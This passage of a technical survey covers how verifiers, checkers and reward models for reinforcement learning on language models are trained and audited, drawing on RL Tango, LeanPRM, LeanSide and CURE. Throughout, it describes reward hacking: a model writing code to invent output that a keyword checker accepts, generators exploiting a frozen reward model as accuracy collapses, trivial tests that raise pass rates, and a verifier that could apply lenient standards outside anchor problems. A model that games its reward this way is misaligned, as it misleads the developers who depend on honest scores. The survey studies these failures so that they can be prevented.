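Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding known errors to an exact checker for arithmetic problems. Both moderate random errors and the rejection of correct answers in a particular format delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. When the checker accepted any output containing a chosen word, the result depended on the word. Accuracy stalled below its normal level with a word that fitted easily into ordinary reasoning, and fell almost to zero with one that led the model to write code and invent its output.

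The outcome in these experiments depended largely on how often the untrained model already showed the behaviour linked to the trigger, and on whether that behaviour tended to go with correct answers. The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. In one test, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one. Accepting wrong answers on only one side lowered the initial false-positive rate but made the final result worse, probably because training then pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

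Not every repeatable false positive is exploitable in this way. Zhang trained one model with the original Python tests and another with the larger set. The original tests raised the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on new tasks the two models finished only 0.20 points apart. Each weak test suite accepted wrong programs specific to its task, and Zhang found no sign that the model had learned a general trick. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so a larger model or one trained for longer might learn one.

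A source that errs mostly by rejecting correct solutions is usually safer than one that accepts wrong ones, provided some correct solutions still get through. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues made the checker reject every answer written in English, and one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. But if a checker rejects every answer in some subject, the generator can learn nothing from that subject.

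### Checking the checker before training

A team can find many of these errors with little effort by running the untrained generator's outputs through the checker and reading the ones it rejects. Yu (2026) recommends this in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, after a study of AI agents doing simulated banking, travel and office tasks. The checker in that study was a program that applied written rules to each action, and its verdicts later served as training labels. It flagged 71 of the untrained agent's successful runs for breaking a rule, but in 26 of these it had rejected an action that the user had asked for.

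Yu trained the agent without correcting the rules. The effect was clearest for bank payments, because the program had rejected the only successful payments in the training data and the agent had no approved example to learn from. On new tasks, permitted payments fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs.

For a generator that solves problems, the check could go as follows.

1. Sample several solutions to each problem from the untrained model. Zhang used 16.
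2. Run the checker and record acceptances, rejections and crashes separately. One of the checkers that Xin tested returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites, and a training script could easily count these as rejections.
3. Read the rejected solutions, starting with problems on which the checker rejects every sample. Early in one training run, Xu and colleagues found that the checker saw no correct solution for 50% of problems, while the true figure was 35%.
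4. Test the accepted solutions with a stricter method, such as extra unit tests or an expert's reading. In Zhang's study, the false positives found this way before training were a good guide to which tasks would later reward wrong programs (a rank correlation of 0.80).
5. Repair the faulty keys, rules and tests, then run the check again.

The third step should come before any filtering by difficulty. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common practice of removing problems that the untrained model always or never solves. This saves computation, but a problem the model never solves may have a wrong answer key, and removing it hides a fault that could affect other problems.

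The untrained model will not show tricks that the generator learns later, so the team should repeat the check on outputs from trained models. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes such an audit of checking programs written by a language model. One of the researchers, who had graduate training in the relevant mathematics, judged 177 outputs from trained models, 101 accepted and 76 rejected, and traced no error to a faulty checker. If the 101 were a random sample of acceptances, faulty checkers could still have caused up to about 3% of acceptances, at 95% confidence.

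## Mixing problems with known answers into verifier training

Problems with known answers are a convenient anchor because their answer keys can be used to label any solution, including new ones the generator writes as it changes. Training with these problems takes five steps.

1. Choose problems with trusted answers, after checking both the key and the program that applies it.
2. Have the current generator solve them.
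3. Label each solution by comparing its final answer with the key.
4. Show the verifier each problem and solution, but not the key, and sample several verdicts. Reward the verdicts that match the label.
5. Update the verifier, train the generator for a few steps with the new verifier's judgments, and return to step 2.

The generator can also work on problems without a key, where its only reward is the judgment of the verifier trained on these anchors.

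### The two rewards in RL Tango

*RL Tango* follows this procedure with two models of 7 billion parameters each. All of its 455,000 training problems have an answer key, so the generator's reward can come directly from the key. The verifier adds more detailed feedback on individual steps.

The generator earns 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. The verifier also marks each step as correct or incorrect. In a solution with K steps, each "correct" adds 1/K and each "incorrect" subtracts 1/K, so the generator gains nothing by splitting its work into more steps. The training algorithm turns each kind of reward into an advantage and combines the two:

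advantage = (1 − α) × answer advantage + α × step advantage

With GRPO, the weight α on step feedback starts at 0.1 and shrinks to 0.001. Step feedback therefore matters most early in training, and exploiting the verifier later adds less to the generator's reward.

The verifier receives a reward of 1 if its final verdict on the whole solution agrees with the answer key, plus up to 0.8 for following the required format. Training uses no labels for individual steps.

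The verifier trains alone for the first 40 steps so that it is reasonably accurate before it guides the generator. After that, the verifier takes one training step for every three generator steps. In each verifier step, the generator writes a new solution to every problem in the batch, and the verifier judges each solution several times.

This design tightly limits joint drift. If the verifier became lenient, the next update against the answer key would correct it toward the right grades, and the key also supplies at least 90% of the weight in the generator's advantage. A system that trained on many problems without keys would have much less protection.

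### When the verifier rejects everything

At first the generator solves few problems, so most of the labels are "incorrect". With ordinary GRPO, the verifier in *RL Tango* soon judged every solution incorrect. In a batch with 10 correct solutions and 90 wrong ones, such a verifier is right 90% of the time, but its verdicts don't help distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones. Its false-positive rate is 0% and its false-negative rate is 100%, so J is 0.

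The verifier cannot easily recover from this state. If all its verdicts on a solution are "incorrect", every advantage is zero and the verifier learns nothing from that solution, even if it is correct.

The remedy was to multiply the verifier's advantages for each label by a weight inversely proportional to the square root of the number of solutions with that label.

| Label | Solutions | Weight of each (1/√n) | Total weight | Share of total |
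|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 0.316 | 3.16 | 25% |
| Incorrect | 90 | 0.105 | 9.49 | 75% |

Each correct solution counts three times as much as a wrong one, which raises their share of the total weight from 10% to 25%. Weights of 1/n would make the two shares equal, but each correct solution would then count nine times as much as a wrong one, and a mistaken "correct" label would do more damage. The algorithm also averages over recent batches so that one unusual batch does not change the weights abruptly.

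A developer needs to apply the weights from the start, because multiplying an advantage of zero has no effect. Once the generator solves 90 problems out of 100, the same formula gives the larger weight to wrong solutions instead, which counteracts a drift towards accepting every solution.

### Gains from training both models

After 200 generator steps, the average score on five mathematics tests was 46.1% with *RL Tango* and 37.0% with GRPO and the answer key alone. Gains were similar with two other reinforcement learning algorithms. Accuracy on AIME 2025, a hard competition, rose from 10% to 20%, but that is only three more of its 30 problems. On four tests outside mathematics, the average rose from 57.6% to 61.1%.

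The verifier improved too. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate the errors in a solution, it scored 43.9. A standard instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 32.6, and one with 72 billion parameters scored 45.5.

To find out whether both models needed training, the researchers used a simple task in which the model joins the last letters of several words and a program can label every step. When they froze the generator, the verifier improved quickly and then levelled off. When they froze the verifier, its inaccurate step feedback kept the generator from improving for 20 training steps. The generator finished below one trained with no verifier, even though its answers were also checked against a correct answer key.

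### A correct verdict for the wrong reason

A verdict label tells the verifier only whether a whole solution is correct, not where the error is. The verifier can therefore earn the full reward for a correct verdict even when its explanation is false.

An example printed in *RL Tango* asks how many integers n make this expression a real number, with logarithms to base 10:

√[(log n² − (log n)²) / (log n − 3)]

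The answer is 901, because the expression is real for n = 1 and for every integer from 100 to 999. The generator answered 1,000, and the verifier correctly rejected the solution. But its explanation confuses the range of log n with the range of n, wrongly objects to including n = 1, and gives a count of 899. The verdict matches the answer key, so training would reinforce this explanation as strongly as a sound one.

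False explanations matter whenever the generator learns from them. In *RL Tango*, the verifier's marks on individual steps are part of the generator's reward. In other systems, the generator uses the verifier's criticism to revise its solution, and a false criticism can mislead it.

### Learning from a copy that sees the solution

A model that cannot find a flaw by itself can often find it when it has a correct solution for comparison. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, use this difference to train a verifier without human-written criticisms. They run the same model with two prompts. The teacher sees the problem, the generator's attempt and a reference solution, while the student sees only the problem and the attempt. Training makes the student's criticism more like the teacher's, by minimising

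L = E[D(V_student(· | x, y) ‖ V_teacher(· | x, y, y*))] + λ L_verdict

Here x is the problem, y is the attempt and y* is the reference solution. Each V is a probability distribution over possible responses, each of which consists of a verdict and a criticism. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they match. E is an average over problems and attempts. λ sets the weight of the second term, which rewards verdicts that agree with the answer key.

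During training, the student writes its own criticism and learns from how the teacher would have continued it. Wu and Raghunathan also tried having the student copy the teacher's finished criticisms, but this brought no improvement. They suspect that a student trained this way never learned to continue from its own wording, which it has to do when used.

They tested the verifier in a loop in which the generator writes a solution, the verifier accepts or criticises it, and the generator revises, for up to 20 rounds. The hardest problems were those that the generator, Qwen3-8B, had failed in all 32 earlier attempts. On the hardest mathematics problems, the loop with the trained verifier reached 5.5% accuracy, against 2.7% for the much larger Qwen3-32B without a verifier. On the hardest science problems, accuracy was 21.0% with the trained verifier, 2.1% with an untrained one and 1.5% with none.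 The last figure is above zero presumably because a generator that fails 32 times can still succeed on a later attempt. Training the verifier on verdicts alone helped only marginally in mathematics.

Wu and Raghunathan also tested the value of the criticisms separately from that of the verdicts. They took every verdict from the answer key and varied only the accompanying text. On mathematics problems that the generator had solved in fewer than 20% of attempts, an untrained verifier's criticisms raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points over a notice saying only that the solution appeared incorrect. The trained verifier's criticisms added another 3.2 points.

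The trained verifier still makes false criticisms. In one published example, it marks an elapsed time of 140 hours as incorrect and then gives the correct time as 140 hours. Training the verifier to imitate a copy given more information makes such errors less common, but the loss does not check whether a criticism is true.

The method has also not been tested under the conditions that produce joint drift. Wu and Raghunathan trained the verifier on one generator's solutions, then froze it while they trained the generator further, rewarding it only from the answer key. The generator's first-attempt accuracy rose from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest mathematics problems. But a generator that criticised its own work during training, without reference solutions, improved almost as much. Averaged over the two difficulty levels, it reached 29.8% on first attempts, compared with 31.2% with the trained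 verifier and 23.7% at the start. The trained verifier was more useful when it was also used in testing, where it raised accuracy after 20 rounds from 39.4% to 43.3%.

### Bounding a learned score with a rule

An outside check can also limit what a learned score is able to do. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, combine a rule-based answer checker with a frozen reward model. They rescale the model's scores so that a solution's reward always falls within one of two ranges:

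- from −α to α if the checker rejects it
- from 1 − β to 1 + β if the checker accepts it

With α and β both at 0.05, a rejected solution receives a reward of at most 0.05 and an accepted one at least 0.95. The reward model can rank solutions within each group but cannot rank a rejected solution above an accepted one.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems that the checker handles well. On two tests with answers that are hard to check by rule, the model averaged 66.3%, compared with 57.1% using the checker alone and 54.6% using the reward model alone. The ranges contributed to this gain, since a simple weighted average of the two signals scored at most 61.4% on one of the tests, while the bounded version scored 73.2%.

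The bound offers less protection when the checker gives every solution in a group the same verdict. Suppose it rejects all eight solutions, and the reward model scores four at −0.05 and four at +0.05. The standard deviation is 0.05, so the usual GRPO formula turns these scores into advantages of −1 and +1. The reward model alone then determines what the generator learns from that problem. This lets training continue where the checker misses correct answers, but it also lets the generator exploit the reward model on those problems.

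### Letting an outside check settle each criticism

For tasks such as writing a biography, checking every claim takes a lot of work. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a verifier to pick one claim that is likely to be false, which an external validator then checks. The verifier earns the reward if the claim is false, and the generator earns it if the claim is true. For code, the verifier proposes a test case instead of picking a claim.

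Because the rewards are zero-sum, the two models cannot both gain by agreeing on something false. The verifier also gets no reward for a plausible but mistaken criticism. The scheme is therefore well suited to preventing joint drift, as long as the validator is reliable.

In a test with eight-sentence biographies, Qwen3-8B's factual precision (the share of its claims correct according to Wikipedia) rose from 65.3% to 88.9% with 77,000 validator calls. A method that checked every claim used 439,000 calls and reached 86.7%. A biography with errors can still earn the reward, because the validator checks only the claim that the verifier chose.

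Wu and colleagues then replaced the validator's verdicts with random labels while training the smaller Qwen3-4B. Its precision fell slightly, from 61.9% before training to 60.7% after. Training with the real validator raised it to 81.7%, so most of the benefit depended on correct outside labels.

With the verifier frozen, precision was even higher, at 82.5%, but the biographies contained fewer correct facts than before training (17.8 on average, down from 19.6). The generator had learned to avoid challenges by claiming less. A developer who measured only precision would have preferred the frozen verifier, even though the number of correct facts rose to 21.6 with a co-trained one.

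### What outside signal J-Zero uses

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, describe a system that improves itself "from zero data". One model writes tasks, a generator answers them, and a verifier scores the answers. The verifier learns from pairs of answers whose order the researchers fix in advance, without consulting the verifier's own scores. There are two kinds of pairs:

- The generator's answer ranks above one by the task-writing model, which has had no training in answering.
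- An answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks ranks above the generator's direct answer.

*J-Zero* uses no outside labels in these updates, and it is anchored to outside information only at the start and end of training. The verifier starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model that other researchers trained on curated preference data. Chu and colleagues end training when the average score in either of two groups of benchmarks starts to fall.

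The pairs were not very reliable at first. Chu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to choose the better answer in each pair, and in the first iteration its choice matched the assigned order for 87.9% of the first kind but only 21.1% of the second. The verifier trained on equal numbers of each, so only about 55% of its initial labels were right by this measure. Agreement later rose to between 70% and 80% for the second kind and fell to about 66% for the first.

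Even so, the verifier's accuracy on RM-Bench, an independent test of reward models, rose from 92.6% to 94.0% over ten iterations. Co-training the verifier also helped the generator, which averaged 20.8 on open-ended tasks, compared with 16.4 when the verifier was frozen.

This is good evidence that a verifier that starts out accurate can adapt for a while without fresh outside labels. However, ten iterations are only 150 training steps for the generator, so slow drift might not have had time to appear. The generator and verifier also have separate weights, and a developer without benchmarks would have no similar signal for when to stop.

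### Fresh and stored solutions

Verifier training can use fresh solutions from the current generator or a stored set with fixed labels. In the frozen-generator experiment in *RL Tango*, the verifier stopped improving when the solutions stopped changing, which suggests that fresh solutions are better. Labelling them takes almost no effort with an answer key. But if experts have to grade each new solution, stored examples are often the only affordable choice.

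Dash and colleagues combine stored and fresh examples. The stored examples have trusted labels, which keep the meaning of "correct" independent of what the generator tends to write. The fresh examples, used only when their pseudo-labels are confident, teach the verifier about the generator's current errors. Because shared weights still allow a single model to become more lenient, they add a separate correction for some of the current failures.

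Anchor problems can also become too easy. If the generator solves a problem every time, it produces no wrong solutions for the verifier to learn to reject, and class weighting can't make up for their absence. A developer can replace such problems with harder ones or keep some older wrong solutions in the training data. The old solutions may also help the verifier keep recognizing errors that the generator no longer makes but could make again.

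### The share of anchors in each batch

The systems above range from *RL Tango*, which has an answer key for every problem, to *J-Zero*, which uses no outside labels during training, so they do not show what share of problems with known answers works best in a mixture.

Suppose many solutions share a flaw. The answer key labels these solutions "incorrect" on anchor problems, but the pseudo-labels on other problems are mistakenly "correct". If 20% of these solutions are to anchor problems, a verifier that accepts every flawed solution matches 80% of their labels. Training then teaches the verifier to accept the flaw, even though every anchor label is right.

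Where the pseudo-labels are correct, anchors don't conflict with them, and few anchors may be enough. The effect of anchors therefore depends on their share among solutions that the pseudo-labels get wrong, not on their share of the whole batch. A developer can raise this share by adding anchors, giving them more weight or removing doubtful pseudo-labels, though removing doubtful pseudo-labels doesn't help with the model's confident errors.

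### Anchors that the verifier can recognise

In this example, solutions that look alike have conflicting labels, so the verifier cannot match every label. But if the anchors look different from ordinary problems, the verifier could earn the full reward by learning to reject the flaw on anchors and accept it everywhere else. Its accuracy on anchors would then be perfect, and adding more anchors of the same kind would not correct its behaviour on the other problems.

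This could happen without any intention to deceive, because competition problems with short numerical answers differ in obvious ways from requests for proofs or essays, and training can make a verifier's standards depend on those differences. None of the experiments above isolates this effect, so the concern is based on reasoning about what the training rewards.

The closest evidence comes from a further experiment in which Tao and colleagues trained generators using only a frozen reward model, which its developers had trained on mathematics problems with easily checked answers. When the generator trained on such problems, its accuracy on a standard test rose to about 80% and stayed there. When it trained on problems that had failed the rule-based check, its average reward rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps, while its accuracy fell from about 75% to below 20%. With an equal mixture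 of the two, accuracy reached about 80% at step 100 but fell close to zero by step 150.

So the reward model was much easier to exploit on problems unlike those it was trained on. However, the problems probably differed in difficulty as well as appearance, and a solution can fail the check simply because it is wrong. The reward model was also frozen, so the experiment cannot show whether a co-trained verifier would learn separate standards for anchors and ordinary problems.

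The safest anchors are ordinary problems that the developer selects at random and sends for outside labelling. If that is too expensive, the developer can at least match the anchors to the ordinary problems in prompt, answer format and solution length. For example, the developer can turn a problem with a known numerical answer into a request to prove that the answer is correct, although someone would then have to grade the proof.

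A developer can check for obvious differences between anchors and ordinary items by training a small classifier to tell them apart, using the same text that the verifier sees, and testing it on new examples. If the classifier does clearly better than chance, the verifier could learn the same distinction. Even if it doesn't, a larger verifier might find a difference that the classifier missed.

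## Using proof assistants and unit tests to train verifiers that read natural language

Lean can check only proofs written in its formal language, but it can provide labels for proofs in ordinary English. Developers pair each English sentence with a formal version of the same step. Lean checks the formal version, and the result becomes the sentence's label. The verifier then trains only on the sentences and their labels.

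In one such proof, a sentence states that a + b + c is positive because a, b and c are. The matching line of Lean states a + b + c > 0 and calls a standard routine to prove it. The routine succeeds, so the sentence gets the label "correct". A later sentence states an algebraic identity with a wrong coefficient. Lean cannot prove the matching line, so that sentence gets the label "incorrect".

Code needs less translation because it can be run directly. Unit tests check whether a program works, and the results can be used to label whatever a verifier writes about it.

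### How LeanPRM labels proofs

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) built a training set this way and is the source of the example above. It started with about 17,800 theorems that already had formal statements, so only the proofs needed to be formalized. Each theorem went through four steps.

1. A language model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, writes a proof as numbered steps, each with a sentence of prose and a matching step in Lean. It gets one attempt and never sees Lean's response.
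2. Lean checks the formal proof.
3. A second model call reads the proof and Lean's output. If a step failed, the model decides whether the mathematics or only the formal syntax is at fault. It may repair a syntax error once, and the pipeline keeps the repaired proof only if Lean then accepts it. If nothing failed, the model checks that the sentences say the same as the formal steps.
4. The pipeline labels every step of an accepted proof correct. In a proof with a mathematical error, it labels the steps before the first failure correct, and the failing step and all later steps incorrect.

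The model that writes the proofs gets no feedback from Lean because it would otherwise fix its mistakes or give up, leaving few real errors to label. Its prompt doesn't ask for mistakes, so its errors are ones it made while trying to write a correct proof.

The wording of a proof can still reveal an error. In an earlier version of the pipeline, 55% of the flawed proofs had a phrase such as "does not follow" in the failing step, which marked the step as wrong. In the version without feedback, the figure was about 2%. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed proofs with such phrases because a verifier could learn to look for the phrase instead of the error.

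A verifier could also have scored well by recognising which collection of theorems a proof came from, because most of the correct proofs came from one collection and 93% of the flawed ones from another. To prevent this, the researchers repeated proofs in the training data until each collection had equal numbers of correct and flawed ones.

### The reward for marking steps

The verifier reads the theorem and the numbered sentences, reasons about them, marks each step and gives an overall verdict. Its reward is

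r = 0.7 × R_step + 0.3 × R_verdict

R_verdict is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. For a flawed proof, R_step = R_c × R_i, where R_c is the share of correct steps that the verifier marks correct and R_i is the share of incorrect steps that it marks incorrect. For a correct proof, R_step is 1 if the verifier marks every step correct and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a proof has six steps, and steps 5 and 6 are incorrect. If the verifier flags only step 6, it finds half of the incorrect steps and reaches the right verdict, so the reward is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. Other responses to the same proof would earn the following rewards.

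| Steps flagged as incorrect | R_c | R_i | Verdict on the proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 1 | 1 | Incorrect | 1.00 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 0.75 | 1 | Incorrect | 0.825 |
| 6 only | 1 | 0.5 | Incorrect | 0.65 |
| All six | 0 | 1 | Incorrect | 0.30 |
| None | 1 | 0 | Correct | 0 |

If the reward depended only on the verdict, a verifier that rejected everything would earn the full reward on every flawed proof. Here it usually earns 0.3 on a flawed proof and nothing on a correct one. It still earns the full reward when a proof's first step is wrong, because every step then counts as incorrect and it has flagged them all.

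### Results against human labels

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on these labels with GRPO for 500 updates. For comparison, they trained the same model in the same way on the human step labels in PRM800K.

| Test | Untrained | Human labels | Lean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
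| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

LeanPRM-Bench contains 200 held-out proofs from the same pipeline, and its score is the percentage of proofs on which the verifier marks every step correctly. Since these proofs resemble the training data, the other four tests are better evidence that the skill generalises.

The result on IMO-GradingBench is the most relevant to grading hard proofs. The benchmark contains olympiad proofs with human grades, and its score is balanced accuracy, the average of the verifier's accuracy on correct proofs and on flawed ones. Youden's index J, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, rose from about 0.08 to 0.33 with Lean labels and to 0.14 with human labels. The verifier's errors on these proofs are probably not random, so a J of 0.33 doesn't guarantee that a generator would learn from the verifier. When choosing one of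 16 proofs, the verifier picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. Much larger commercial models had balanced accuracies above 80% without special training.

Training a model to solve problems did not have the same effect. Training another copy of Qwen3-4B to solve competition problems raised its accuracy on held-out ones from 30.0% to 47.5%. But as a verifier it scored 48.3 on LeanPRM-Bench, almost the same as before, and it got slightly worse on the other four tests.

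However, the comparison doesn't show that Lean labels are better than human ones, because the two training sets also contain different kinds of text. PRM800K consists of solutions to problems with short answers, while the Lean-labeled set consists of proofs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not train on the same proofs with labels from a language model, so they cannot tell how much of the gain came from the Lean labels and how much from training on proofs.

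The verifier trained on human labels was 8 points better on ProcessBench, probably in part because the solutions in that test resemble those in PRM800K. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect that most of the gap comes from different standards for what counts as an error. Their labels mark the first step that lacks a justification, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid. In a longer training run, the number of steps their verifier flagged too early by ProcessBench's standard rose from 158 to 379. This fits their explanation, but the training data also changed during that run, and nobody has read the early flags to check.

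In either case, a verifier learns the standard used to label its training data. A developer who wants it to tolerate small gaps in an argument should not train it on data where every gap is labeled an error.

### Auditing the labels

A failed Lean step does not always mean that the mathematics is wrong. To estimate how often the labels were mistaken, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gave 100 proofs to Claude Opus 5 without showing it the labels, and got a usable answer for 99. Claude disagreed with the label on one of the 52 proofs labelled correct. Of the 47 labelled incorrect, it found an error in 27 and none in the other 20.

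A further audit covered individual flagged steps, sorted by the kind of failure the pipeline had recorded. Some kinds concern the formal proof more than the argument, such as applying a Lean theorem whose conditions don't hold as stated. The judge rated 103 of 120 such steps sound, so the researchers removed every proof whose first failure was of this sort, which cut the collection from 13,007 proofs to 10,634.

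Many wrong labels probably remain. In each of the two largest retained categories, unjustified assumptions and invalid inequalities, the judge rated 13 of 30 flagged steps as sound. Most of these seem to be correct steps that failed for formal reasons and that the second model call misclassified. The judge can also be wrong, and it comes from the same model family as the models that wrote the proofs. No human expert checked a sample.

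Most of these errors are the safer kind, because they teach the verifier to reject correct steps rather than accept wrong ones. The audit is less informative about false acceptances: one proof in 52 was disputed, or about 2%, but with so few proofs the true share could be as high as 10%. One training proof labelled correct also contained the word "sorry", which Lean accepts as a placeholder for a missing argument. A developer can avoid this by rejecting any formal proof that contains a placeholder.

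### The translation gap

Lean certifies a formal statement, which may differ in meaning from the natural-language sentence paired with it. A pipeline that uses Lean's result to label the sentence will mark a wrong sentence as correct if its formal counterpart is right, and a sound step as incorrect if the translation fails.

Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, measured how often such mismatches occur. Their system helps students in an advanced undergraduate linear algebra course. Language models translate each step of a student's ordinary-language proof into Lean and try to prove it, and the system returns the result in English. Researchers who knew the course compared 137 student proofs with their translations, and the instructor settled disagreements.

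| Student's step | Number | Unfaithful translations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,038 | 18 (2%) |
| Incorrect | 117 | 22 (19%) |

The translation was thus far less reliable for incorrect steps, which a verifier most needs to learn from. The most common cause was that the translating model silently corrected the student's mistake, although its prompt told it to preserve the student's meaning. For example, a student might leave out a transpose and so multiply two matrices whose dimensions don't match. Lean cannot compile such a statement, and the model kept revising its translation until it compiled, which removed the mistake. In other cases, the student's step was vague and the model turned it into a stronger claim.

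Silent repair hides mistakes from the student in a tutoring system, and in verifier training it could put a wrong step into the data with the label "correct". These labeling errors would be systematic, because the translator repairs some mistakes more readily than others. A generator rewarded through this system would not be penalized for the mistakes that the translator fixes.

The LeanPRM pipeline reduces this risk because the model that writes the formal steps never sees Lean's error messages. But the model can still pair a correct formal step with a faulty sentence, and only another language model checks for that.

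When the translation was faithful, LeanSide rarely accepted a wrong step. The experts found one case, in which the system treated an incorrect claim as a restatement of a known fact and so did not check it. LeanSide rejected 40 of 1,020 correct steps (4%), often because the student had used an unusual approach or had not stated the dimensions of a matrix. Because proofs averaged about eight steps, these false rejections led the system to report an error in 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs.

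LeanSide also translates each formal statement back into English and shows it next to the original step, so that people who don't know Lean can check whether the two match. None of the students knew enough Lean to write a proof, but their judgments of whether the translation matched what they meant agreed with the experts' on 87% of the faithful steps and 83% of the unfaithful ones. A developer could ask mathematicians to check a sample of labels in the same way. This might be harder for them than for the students, who were judging their own proofs and knew what they had meant.

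Lean's output is less useful as written criticism. Guo and colleagues had a model turn Lean's errors into plain English without seeing the student's proof. Experts found that only 61 of the 97 messages about individual steps described the actual error. The others often described a low-level detail that the student would not have thought needed proof.

### Lean labels in a co-training loop

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained their verifier on a fixed set of proofs and did not use it to train a generator. The labels cover mistakes made by Claude models, and another generator might make different ones. To get fresh labels during co-training, a developer could have the generator write paired Lean and prose proofs for some of its problems and show the verifier only the prose. This requires a generator that can write Lean, and problems that already have formal statements.

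Prose written alongside Lean may also look different from ordinary prose. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed proofs that used words such as "tactic" or "compiler", but one published proof still opens with a sentence about reasoning "classically" in order to use "decidability of equality" freely. Few people would begin a proof about prime factors that way. The sentence is there because the Lean proof begins with a command called "classical". As with anchor problems, a verifier could learn to treat such proofs differently, and the classifier test described earlier would help detect the difference.

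### Test results as labels for reviews of code

For code, the simplest method is to reward a verifier for predicting test results. In an early version, *CodeRL* (2022), a critic predicts whether a program will fail to compile, crash, fail a test or pass. *SWE-Critix* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that work on software over many steps. The verifier reads a record of the agent's work and answers yes or no. It receives +1 if the answer agrees with the unit tests and −1 if it doesn't. As with answer keys, the verifier can give a false explanation for a correct verdict.

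Tests can also provide a reward for the explanation. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a critic whose comments go to a fixed generator, which then revises its program. The critic's reward depends on how well the generator corrects the program. This favours useful comments, though a false comment can still earn a reward if it prompts a good revision.

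Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, train the critic and the generator together. For each problem the generator writes eight programs, and the critic writes a short diagnosis of each and gives a probability that it will pass. The test run then supplies three training signals for the critic:

- whether each program passed
- which programs should score higher than others, since a passing program should beat a failing one by at least 0.2
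- what type of failure occurred, such as a timeout or a wrong import

The generator learns from both the tests and the critic, but the critic's influence depends on its agreement with the tests:

advantage = A + 0.5 × ρ × S

Here A is the usual GRPO advantage from the test results, S is the critic's score standardised in the same way, and ρ is the rank correlation between A and S across the group of eight programs. During joint training, ρ rose from 0.18 at the start to 0.71 at the end, which raised the weight on the critic's score from 0.09 to about 0.36. When all eight programs pass or all fail, the correlation is undefined, so the critic presumably adds nothing.

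With this method, Qwen3-8B averaged 48.3% on six programming benchmarks, compared with 44.9% when it trained on test results alone. Without the factor ρ it reached 46.0%, which suggests that limiting an unreliable critic is important. Training the critic first and the generator afterwards gave 46.2%. Joint training also improved the critic's calibration, reducing the average gap between its stated probability and the actual pass rate from 0.213 for an untrained critic to 0.061.

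Cao and He saw no reward hacking, but every program in their training had test results, so the critic was never the only source of reward. The tests also confirm only the type of failure. If a program returns the wrong value, the critic can get full credit for naming that type of failure even if it explains the cause incorrectly.

### When the tests are trained too

A verifier can criticize code by writing tests, which a computer can run, instead of comments. But a test may be wrong, for example if it expects 7 where the right output is 8. Co-training adds the risk that the tests become trivial. If the verifier is rewarded whenever good programs pass, it can write a test that every program passes, and pass rates then rise without any improvement in the code.

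Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, designed CURE to prevent joint drift. One model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem, and trusted tests from the dataset determine which programs are correct. A generated test that passes every correct program earns one point for each wrong program it fails. A generated test that fails any correct program loses one point for each wrong program it passes.

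| New test | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and demanding | 6 of 6 | 3 of 10 | +7 |
| Trivial | 6 of 6 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Mistaken | 5 of 6 | 4 of 10 | −4 |

This reward comes from an analysis of when imperfect tests can still identify correct programs. Let p be the share of generated tests that are valid, a the chance that a wrong program passes a valid test, and b the chance that a wrong program passes an invalid one. The model assumes that a correct program passes every valid test and fails every invalid one. On average, a correct program then passes a larger share of the tests than a wrong program by

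μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b

If μ is positive and test results are independent, enough tests will almost certainly rank a correct program above a wrong one. For example, μ is 0.25 when half of the tests are valid, a is 0.4 and b is 0.1.

Independence is doubtful when one model writes both the programs and the tests. If it misreads a problem, its wrong programs may pass its wrong tests because both share the misreading. With b at 0.8, μ in the example falls to −0.1, and adding more tests makes the wrong program more likely to win. CURE's trusted tests guard against this during training, but they are unavailable when the model later judges programs with its own tests.

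CURE raised the share of valid tests by an average of 37.8 percentage points and the accuracy of the model's programs by 5.3 points. In a 150-step run, a trained 4-billion-parameter tester supplied all the rewards for a different generator, with results close to those from trusted tests.

Wang, Yang and colleagues describe the method as needing no ground-truth code. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that it still needs reference supervision, because the trusted tests decide which programs count as correct.

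### Testers that try to break the code

Another way to discourage trivial tests is to reward the tester when programs fail. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses two separate models with opposing goals, much as *RLAC* does with claims and test cases. They argue that a single model that writes both programs and tests should not read a program while writing tests for it, since it could write easy tests and collect the reward for passing them. With separate models, the tester can read the code and look for its particular weaknesses. The paper's main comparisons don't include a single model that can read the code, so they don't show how serious this problem would be.

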